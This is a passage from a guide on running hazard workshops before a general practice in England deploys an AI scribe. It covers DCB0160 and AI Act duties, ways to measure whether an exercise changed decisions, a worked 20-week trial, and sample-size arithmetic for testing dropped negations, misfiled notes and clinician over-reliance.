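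England's clinical safety standards are stricter. DCB0160, which requires a practice to have a hazard log and safety case, has legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The organization must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, and its senior management must authorize the deployment and accept any remaining risk.

| Rule | Status | What the deployer produces | What could stop the deployment |
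|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, impact assessment | Applies from December 2027 to some deployers | An assessment and a notice to the authorities | Only the deployer's own judgment |
| AI Act, monitoring | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Records of how the system is working | A duty to suspend use if the system presents a risk |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | A documented assessment | Only the deployer's own judgment |
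| DCB0160 | In force in England | A hazard log and safety case | A senior manager who refuses to authorize it |

The authorization under DCB0160 is the most useful of these before a launch, because a specific person must approve the launch and could refuse. It is of little use if that person signs a safety case received the evening before the scribe goes live.

### Four ways to measure the effect

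The simplest way for a practice to check whether its exercise was only for show is to have the decision-makers write down, before the workshop, two or three findings that would make them delay or change the launch. One such finding might be "more than one trial note in twenty omits a drug." Rae and Alexander found that investigators criticized the lack of criteria fixed in advance for the 787's batteries, and that without such criteria people can declare almost any result acceptable. A manager could choose a threshold that no finding would ever reach, but colleagues can at least see it and object.

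After the workshop, there are four things to measure, and each is easy to misread.

**The share of actions completed** can be measured with only a hazard log that has names and dates. But people finish the easy actions first. A practice that completes 10 of 12 actions can report 83%, even if all ten were additions to the staff guidance and the two left undone were longer appointments on Mondays and no scribe when an interpreter is present. The game-development teams that kept their designs as complex as before would have scored respectably on this measure. It helps to keep a separate count of actions that work without anyone having to remember something, such as a changed template.

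One measure is whether the workshop changed any decisions. The practice writes down its plan beforehand, including the product, settings, appointments and launch date, then compares it with the plan a week after the workshop. Of the possible measures, this one comes closest to the definition of risk theater. But a sound plan may need no changes, and some changes would have happened anyway. A manager who wants the workshop to look effective can also leave an obvious mistake in the plan for people to find. The measure is more informative over many workshops. If a health service has held thirty and none has changed a launch date, a setting or a contract, it's hard to believe that none of the plans needed changing.

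A facilitator can test a workshop by picking a failure that has already happened elsewhere, perhaps from another practice's incident reports, and seeing whether the team comes up with it unprompted. The torpedo experiment scored teams partly in this way. A single hidden hazard is a weak test, because a workshop that finds a third of all hazards will miss it two times out of three. With five, such a workshop would still miss all of them about 13% of the time. The result also depends on whether the facilitator picked easy hazards, and it shows only whether the team can find a hazard, not whether anyone will act on it. The facilitator should reveal the hidden hazards at the end of the session, since the staff need to know about them before the launch.

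One measure of a hazard workshop is the share of later incidents that were on its list. Shebl and colleagues used it when they compared two hospital teams' lists with three years of incident reports. It uses real events, but it takes months, misses whatever staff don't report and rewards vague entries, since "human error" matches almost anything. It can also penalize a practice for acting on its list. Suppose an AI scribe has 20 hazards, each of which would cause one incident in the first year, and the workshop lists 10 of them. The share would be 50% if the practice fixed nothing, but zero if it fixed all 10 listed hazards before the scribe went live.

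| What the practice does | Incidents from listed hazards | Incidents from unlisted hazards | Share on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes nothing | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Fixes 8 of the listed hazards | 2 | 10 | 17% |

The second practice has 8 fewer incidents but a much worse score, so it is better to consider listed and unlisted incidents separately. An unlisted incident means the workshop missed a hazard, while a listed one means somebody foresaw the hazard and the practice did too little about it. The latter finding is more uncomfortable and more likely to reveal that the exercise was done for show.

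### The case for talking anyway

People who run these exercises often say that the conversation matters more than the document. A doctor who has spent an hour discussing dropped allergies may read the next draft more carefully, even if the launch date, settings and hazard log don't change. Some evidence supports this. People who used Farsight got better at spotting harms on their own, and the radiation staff in Ehsan and colleagues' study connected their near misses with fading skills only once they began to talk.

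Rae and Provan offer a different defense. They argue that safety work may be necessary even if it prevents no injuries, because others won't let an organization get on with its main business unless it convinces them it is doing enough about safety. This explains well why a practice would hold a workshop, but it gives patients no reason to feel safer.

The vigilance argument is better, and it is compatible with the definition of risk theater. If a doctor decides to compare every list of drugs with the transcript because of something a nurse said in the meeting, the workshop has changed a decision, though not one of management's. But the exercise could also make staff less vigilant. Guillén points out that Clarke wavers between saying that fantasy documents have no effect and saying that they make organizations less vigilant, and suspects that the second view is right. Staff who know that the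 practice has a thick safety case may assume that somebody has dealt with the problem. The online pre-mortem experiments give little reassurance, since people who had imagined failure were no more likely to take an opportunity to improve their results.

A practice can find out which effect it got. Before the workshop, and again a month or two later, each doctor could check ten drafts from acted consultations, some with a drug or an allergy deliberately removed. The second set must be about as hard as the first. Doctors will read more carefully when they know it's a test, so both scores will overstate how many omissions they usually catch. If they catch more the second time, the discussion may have been worth the hour even though no document changed. If they catch fewer, the decline is a new hazard to record in the practice's log.

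## A worked exercise for an AI scribe in a clinic

An invented general practice in England shows how the methods fit together. Its six doctors each see about 26 patients a day, and it plans to use an AI scribe that writes notes into its record system. The exercise lasts 20 weeks, most of which is a trial with real patients.

| When | Step | Who does it | Output | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
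| Week 1 | Fix the decision and name who may stop it | The partners | One signed page | Judgment, with some support from accident reports |
| Weeks 1–3 | Get the supplier's results, watch the work, collect incidents | The facilitator, in about 10 hours | A diagram of the work and a sealed list of known failures | Field studies of scribes |
| Week 4 | Hold the session | Seven participants and the facilitator | A hazard list with objections | Experiments for the silent writing, judgment for the order |
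| Weeks 5–7 | Test the worst failures without patients | The doctors and the technician | Results and changed settings | A simulation for the planted errors, judgment for the pass marks |
| Weeks 8–19 | Try the scribe with patients who agree | All six doctors | 300 notes checked against recordings | Statistics for the sample size, judgment for the limits |
| Week 20 | Decide | The named partner | A written decision | Judgment |

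Researchers have studied parts of this procedure, but nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. A practice can change the steps that are based on judgment.

### Before the session

The partners start by writing down what they have to decide, which is whether all six doctors will use the scribe for all appointments from week 21. Asking only whether the scribe is safe would be too vague, while this question allows several answers, including only some appointments, different settings or no scribe at all. On the same page, the partners list two or three findings that would change their answer and name one partner who may stop the launch, preferably not the one who chose the product. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) similarly bars clinical safety officers from having delivery targets that could conflict with giving objective advice.

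The trust asks suppliers for their hazard log and safety case as soon as it signs a contract. The practice should ask before signing, while it can still choose another product, and should find out who produced the supplier's error figures and how. NHS England keeps a registry of scribes whose suppliers certify themselves. According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the agency makes only preliminary checks that the evidence is complete.

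Official approval does not guarantee that an AI scribe is accurate, as Ontario found. In May 2026, the province's auditor general reported on tests in which 20 approved scribes each processed two simulated consultations. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that every product had a problem with at least one consultation and that 17 missed key details. CP24 (2026) reports that the ministry gave accuracy relatively little weight when it assessed vendors. Doctors writing in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* thought the most significant finding was that officials had relied on vendors' own information without verifying it.

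The consultant Will Falk replied, in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), that these were 2024 products and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The products have probably improved, so the counts are weak evidence of today's error rates. But the practice needs to test the clinician's review rather than assume it works.

Next, the facilitator watches people work. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports on 16 hours of observing consultations in two English general practices and two hospital clinics. Some clinicians switched the recording off when a patient left. Others paused it, asked the next patient for consent and switched it on again. A diagram based on the supplier's manual would probably show a separate recording for each patient and miss the second practice.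 Secretaries also spent time reworking the notes, which an observer who stayed in the consulting room would not have seen.

Half a day should be enough for this practice: two hours in an ordinary clinic, an hour with the records clerk, and an hour of acted consultations in which two doctors try the scribe.

The facilitator also lists failures that have already happened. The practice's own incident reports show how often notes go wrong without AI. The 618 findings that Fox and colleagues released cover failures elsewhere. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which speaks for patients, found these errors. The facilitator keeps the list in an envelope until the staff have written their own.

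### Seven participants

The practice invites:

- a doctor who likes the scribe and another who often runs late
- a receptionist, who knows which clinics overrun and what patients complain about
- the records clerk, who sends the letters and files the replies
- a patient
- the practice's technician, who knows how the record system behaves
- an engineer from the supplier

The facilitator checks the list by naming, for each step on the diagram, someone in the group who has done it. Nobody in the group receives the finished letters, so the facilitator phones a local pharmacist beforehand and brings the answers to the session.

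How many people to invite is a judgment, because a larger group will notice more hazards but give each person less time to speak. Appt Health's *How to Run a Really Good DCB0160 Hazard Workshop* (2026), a supplier's account of a session on its patient-recall software in east London, describes 13 attendees and a two-hour agenda. About 90 minutes covered specific hazards and controls, or about seven minutes per person. Seven people would have had almost 13 minutes each. The London group had a reason to be larger, since it represented a whole network of practices.

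NHS organizations differ on whether to invite patients to hazard workshops. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys lists service users and carers among the attendees, and patient advisers took part in a 2019 workshop recorded in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*. Appt Health's advice on who to invite mentions neither patients nor receptionists.

The facilitator comes from outside the project, perhaps from a neighboring practice. The London network used an outside safety officer who was also a GP, so he could follow the clinical discussion. He had read the supplier's documents beforehand and brought a list of priority hazards. Appt Health recommends allowing at least two weeks for this preparation.

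A supplier who is invited can agree to changes on the spot, as Appt Health's founder could, but staff may soften their criticism in front of the people who built the product. In this exercise the engineer gives a demonstration, stays out of the pre-mortem and returns for the guide words.

### Two and a half hours

| Start | Activity | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The engineer records an acted consultation and shows the draft. The facilitator reads out the decision and says who may stop the launch. | A shared picture of the product |
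| 0:15 | The facilitator announces that the scribe has failed. Everyone writes down reasons in silence for five minutes, and the group then hears them one at a time. | A list in the participants' own words |
| 0:45 | The group applies four guide words each to drafting, sign-off and filing. | Up to 12 worksheet rows |
| 1:35 | During a ten-minute break, the facilitator opens the envelope and marks what the group has missed. | Additions to the list |
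| 1:45 | The group looks for harm to people who are not in the room. | Further hazards and questions for outsiders |
| 2:05 | Each person privately estimates how often the main failures would happen, then picks three to test. | Choices and objections |
| 2:25 | Each person writes down one thing they will do themselves. | Personal actions |

The pre-mortem could be even shorter. McDermott recommends two minutes of writing and less than half an hour in total, and asks people to be more specific than "budget, time, or management". The last agenda item also comes from McDermott, who wants people to leave with something they can do about the problem.

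Silent writing comes before the guide words because any list directs people's attention. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys instead sends participants its guide words before the workshop. Appt Health began with two core risks, that the software would recall the wrong patients or fail to recall the right ones, and every hazard on its prepared list was a version of one of these. This was efficient, as the group got through 11 hazards in two hours, and people still contributed. One GP pointed out that staff sometimes record an event under the date they enter it instead of the date it happened, which affects whom the software recalls.

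But that discussion had no obvious place for a hazard unrelated to recall. Appt Health also advises telling participants that the goal is not "to find reasons to block deployment". The practice's facilitator should instead tell them that finding a reason to delay is acceptable. No experiment has compared these orders in a real hazard workshop, so the evidence for writing first comes from laboratory studies of how prompts narrow people's answers.

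The group looks for harm to absent people later because it needs the diagram to do so. The facilitator traces the note to each reader outside the clinic and asks what that reader would receive, whether they could tell it was wrong, and whom they would tell. The group also considers patients unlike the one in the room. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, asked 141 British GPs who use scribes which consultations produced more errors. The most common answers were consultations with several people present (38%), complex histories (35%) and patients whose first language is not English (31%).

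Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys may leave out functions that could harm only staff, or harm patients only very indirectly. This limit keeps a workshop manageable, but a practice that applied it strictly might never discuss patients who keep quiet about their drinking because a device is listening. There is an easy remedy that needs no test. epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026) advises doctors to offer to turn the scribe off for sensitive topics and write that part themselves.

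The receptionist may have to contradict a doctor, so participants write their reasons on identical cards and the facilitator reads them out in mixed order. The drawback is that people can't take credit for spotting a flaw. The cards don't make anyone truly anonymous in a group of seven, so anyone who is worried can phone the facilitator the day before. When the group works through the guide words, the receptionist and the clerk speak before the doctors.

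The record should also include disagreements. In the workshops behind the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, participants described each hazard's consequences, causes and existing controls, rated its risk and suggested further mitigations. The practice adds a column for objections and doesn't average people's estimates. Participants in the practice's exercise have two more days to send objections to the facilitator, and the partner who has the authority to stop the launch answers each one in writing.

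### Three failures and their tests

The group can turn a scenario into a test once it can say what someone would see if it happened and how the practice would respond. The practice chose three failures.

| | Dropped negation | Note in the wrong record | Clinician stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Compare 300 signed notes with their recordings | Try to misfile a note in a test system | Plant 24 errors in drafts of acted consultations |
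| Control | Doctors say important negatives in full sentences | The software files a draft only in the record that was open when recording began | Each clinic keeps two appointments free for checking |
| Monitor | 20 random notes a month | A weekly list of notes signed after the next record was opened | Each doctor's edits, and a repeat of the planted errors every six months |
| Owner | A doctor | The practice manager | The partner who sets the appointment schedule |
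| Stop condition | One reversal pauses the trial, and a second ends it | One misfiled note stops all use the same day | No launch if the doctors catch fewer than 18 of the 24 errors |

The owners are people who can act on the cause. The receptionist could count unread drafts but couldn't lengthen the Monday clinic. All the numbers in the stop conditions are judgments, though one can calculate how often some would raise a false alarm.

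### A dropped negation

A scribe can turn "no chest pain" into "chest pain", or turn a real symptom into a denial. Fox and colleagues found 16 false denials in notes from two of the three products they tested, all from four consultations. In one case, a patient with inflamed knees had swelling and redness on examination, but the note recorded both as absent. A practice that tested only a few consultations could easily miss such errors or greatly overestimate how common they are, so this practice picks notes at random from all six doctors throughout the trial.

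The doctors agree in advance to count as an error any signed note that wrongly says whether a patient has a particular symptom, sign or allergy. This takes five minutes and prevents a long argument later. Fox and colleagues could verify a failure in 28% to 97% of the notes in their sample, depending on the standard they applied.

The readers should be people, and no doctor should check their own notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models asked to check notes performed near chance at spotting omissions. A model could reasonably make a first pass for reversed statements, since these are visible in the note, but anyone comparing a note with its recording will also want to look for missing facts.

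The control is for doctors to say "so you've had no chest pain" when a patient answers by shaking their head. Some of the clinicians Cresswell and colleagues interviewed already spoke more explicitly because of the scribe. Some thought this improved the consultation, while one GP felt "a bit more robotic". Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys checks whether each new control could create new hazards, and this one might if doctors start talking to the software instead of the patient.

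### What 300 clean notes show

Suppose the doctors check n notes and find no reversals. If the true error rate is p, and errors occur independently, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with it is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

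p ≈ 3/n

If the doctors check 300 notes and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1%. The practice writes 156 notes a day, so at that rate one or two patients a day would have a symptom or allergy reversed in their notes. To bring the bound down to one a week, the doctors would have to check about 2,300 notes without finding an error. The practice therefore still needs the control and the monitoring after a clean sample.

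The bound also holds only if readers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, it rises to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%. If all the notes come from two careful doctors, the bound is little guide to the error rate in the other four doctors' notes.

Checking 300 notes at five minutes each takes 25 hours, or about four hours per doctor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a review of similar size, in which 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes they had written with a scribe over two months.

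The first reversal pauses the trial for an investigation, and the second ends it. Ending the trial at the first reversal would often reject an acceptable scribe. Suppose the practice could accept one reversal in 1,000 notes, because doctors also make such mistakes when they type. A scribe with that error rate would still produce at least one reversal in 300 notes about 26% of the time, but it would produce two or more only about 4% of the time. A scribe with a 1% error rate would produce two or more about 80% of the time.

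### A note in the wrong record

Misfiled notes may be very rare, so the technician tries to cause one, using invented patients in a test system, rather than looking for them in a random sample. The first attempt is based on the pause that Cresswell and colleagues observed. The technician pauses a recording, opens the next patient's record and resumes, to see whether both conversations end up in one note. The technician also tries signing a late draft after opening another record, and disconnecting the internet halfway through.

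If any of these works even once, the hazard is real and the practice doesn't need an error rate. The practice asks the supplier to tie each draft to the record that was open when recording began. Until then, doctors have to sign each note before opening the next record, which will be hard to keep up in a late clinic.

The clerk should compare record numbers to spot a misfiled note, because the name in the draft isn't reliable. When Fox and colleagues played consultations in which the patient's name was inaudible, the products sometimes made one up. One note gave the patient's name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

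This stop condition is stricter than the one for reversals because a misfiled note affects two patients and shows that the control has failed. One patient has false information in their record, and the other's record is missing the consultation.

### A clinician who stops checking

Doctors may fail to check properly from the start. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) summarizes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. The physicians all came from one hospital system, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and they were checking messages rather than notes.

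The practice runs a similar test. Each of its six doctors checks ten drafts from acted consultations, four of which contain a planted error, making 24 errors in all. Doctors who did no better than those in the simulation would catch six to eight, far below the pass mark of 18. This stop condition could therefore easily delay the launch, and the partners should decide beforehand whether they would accept that. The practice must never plant errors in real patients' notes.

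Time to check notes is worth protecting. A 2026 review, *For the record*, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or almost two hours a day for 26 patients. Most of the GPs surveyed by Blease and colleagues said scribes saved them time on documentation, so real checks are probably much shorter, either because the drafts need less work or because doctors skip part of the check. Keeping two appointments free in each clinic won't provide 4.5 minutes a note, but it will show whether a little extra time makes a difference.

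Ontario's auditor general recommended another control, software that makes users attest that they have reviewed each note, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. This creates a clear record of responsibility, but a doctor can still tick the box without reading the draft.

Edits are more informative than a ticked box. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters and found that clinicians most often changed orders for tests and procedures, symptoms, and prescriptions. If a doctor stops making these edits, either the drafts have improved or the doctor has stopped reading them. The monthly comparison with recordings can show which, because errors will remain in the signed notes if the doctor isn't reading. The figures should go to the doctor first, since doctors who fear punishment could make a few pointless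 edits.

### A failure the practice drops

One card read, "The scribe invents a heart attack and surgeons operate on a healthy patient." It was the most frightening item in the session, and several people wanted to test it.

The practice drops the surgery scenario as a separate item. Surgeons would do their own tests before operating, so the scenario requires several independent failures in a row. The practice could cause one of them, a false diagnosis in a signed note, but doctors would find that when they compare the 300 notes with their recordings. No extra test of the surgery scenario would change the launch, the settings or the schedule.

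The card stays in the log, along with the reason for dropping it and a condition for reopening it, such as a hospital starting to book procedures automatically from the practice's notes. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys likewise keeps its exclusions under review. Dropping an item because it sounds far-fetched would be riskier, since the group may not know how it could happen.

### After the decision

For each failure, the practice sends the supplier's engineers what they need to reproduce it: the acted recording, the draft, the settings, the date and what the note should have said. Acted recordings avoid sharing patients' information. The date matters because the practice may not be able to find out which version it is using. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three products.

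Before their workshop, Appt Health and the London network agreed that the supplier would be responsible for problems with the product, and the practices or their network for problems with the workflow. That settles most cases quickly, but both sides are responsible for unread drafts, since the supplier can redesign the screen and the practice can change the schedule. Each side then takes an action, and one person checks that both get done. A fix may also take a while. In the pilot that Cresswell and colleagues followed, changes to the integrated scribe's templates had to wait for the supplier to validate and test them. If the launch depends on a fix, the practice should not launch until it has tested the fix itself.

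Concerns about a scribe that counts as a medical device should also go to the regulator through its Yellow Card website, as NHS England advises.

The practice sets dates and triggers for repeating parts of the exercise:

- **A model update:** The technician repeats the filing tests and runs 30 stored recordings of acted consultations within a week. Since the supplier may not announce every update, the technician also runs ten of the recordings each month and looks for large changes.
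- **A new user group:** Before nurses, locums or an interpreter-assisted clinic start using the scribe, one of them joins a one-hour session and the practice checks 30 of the group's first notes.
- **Three months after launch:** The original participants meet again to discuss how they now use the scribe.
- **Every year:** The practice reviews the whole log. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys also updates a safety case that has gone 12 months without a change.

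These intervals are judgments. A practice whose monthly checks keep turning up errors should not wait for the next date.

### A one-hour version

A practice with two doctors can't spare 25 hours for reading notes. It can still define the decision in advance, read the supplier's safety case and bring together a doctor, a receptionist and a patient, with a facilitator from another practice. The group spends 25 minutes on a pre-mortem, 20 applying guide words to the sign-off step and 15 choosing one control, one owner and one stop condition. The technician's filing tests take another hour, and the doctors then check 30 notes.

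Finding no faults in 30 notes still leaves an upper bound of about 10% on the fault rate, but a sample of that size is good at revealing common faults. According to Fox and colleagues, physicians in the pilot with 356 rated notes reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. A fault that common would appear at least once in 30 notes more than 99% of the time. A sample of 30 would miss a fault that occurs in 1% of notes about three times out of four.

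Ten small practices that use the same product with the same settings could check 30 notes each and combine the results. If all 300 are clean, the upper bound for the group as a whole is 1%. One practice could still have a much higher rate, especially if it has more patients who need interpreters, so each practice should also look at its own 30 notes.
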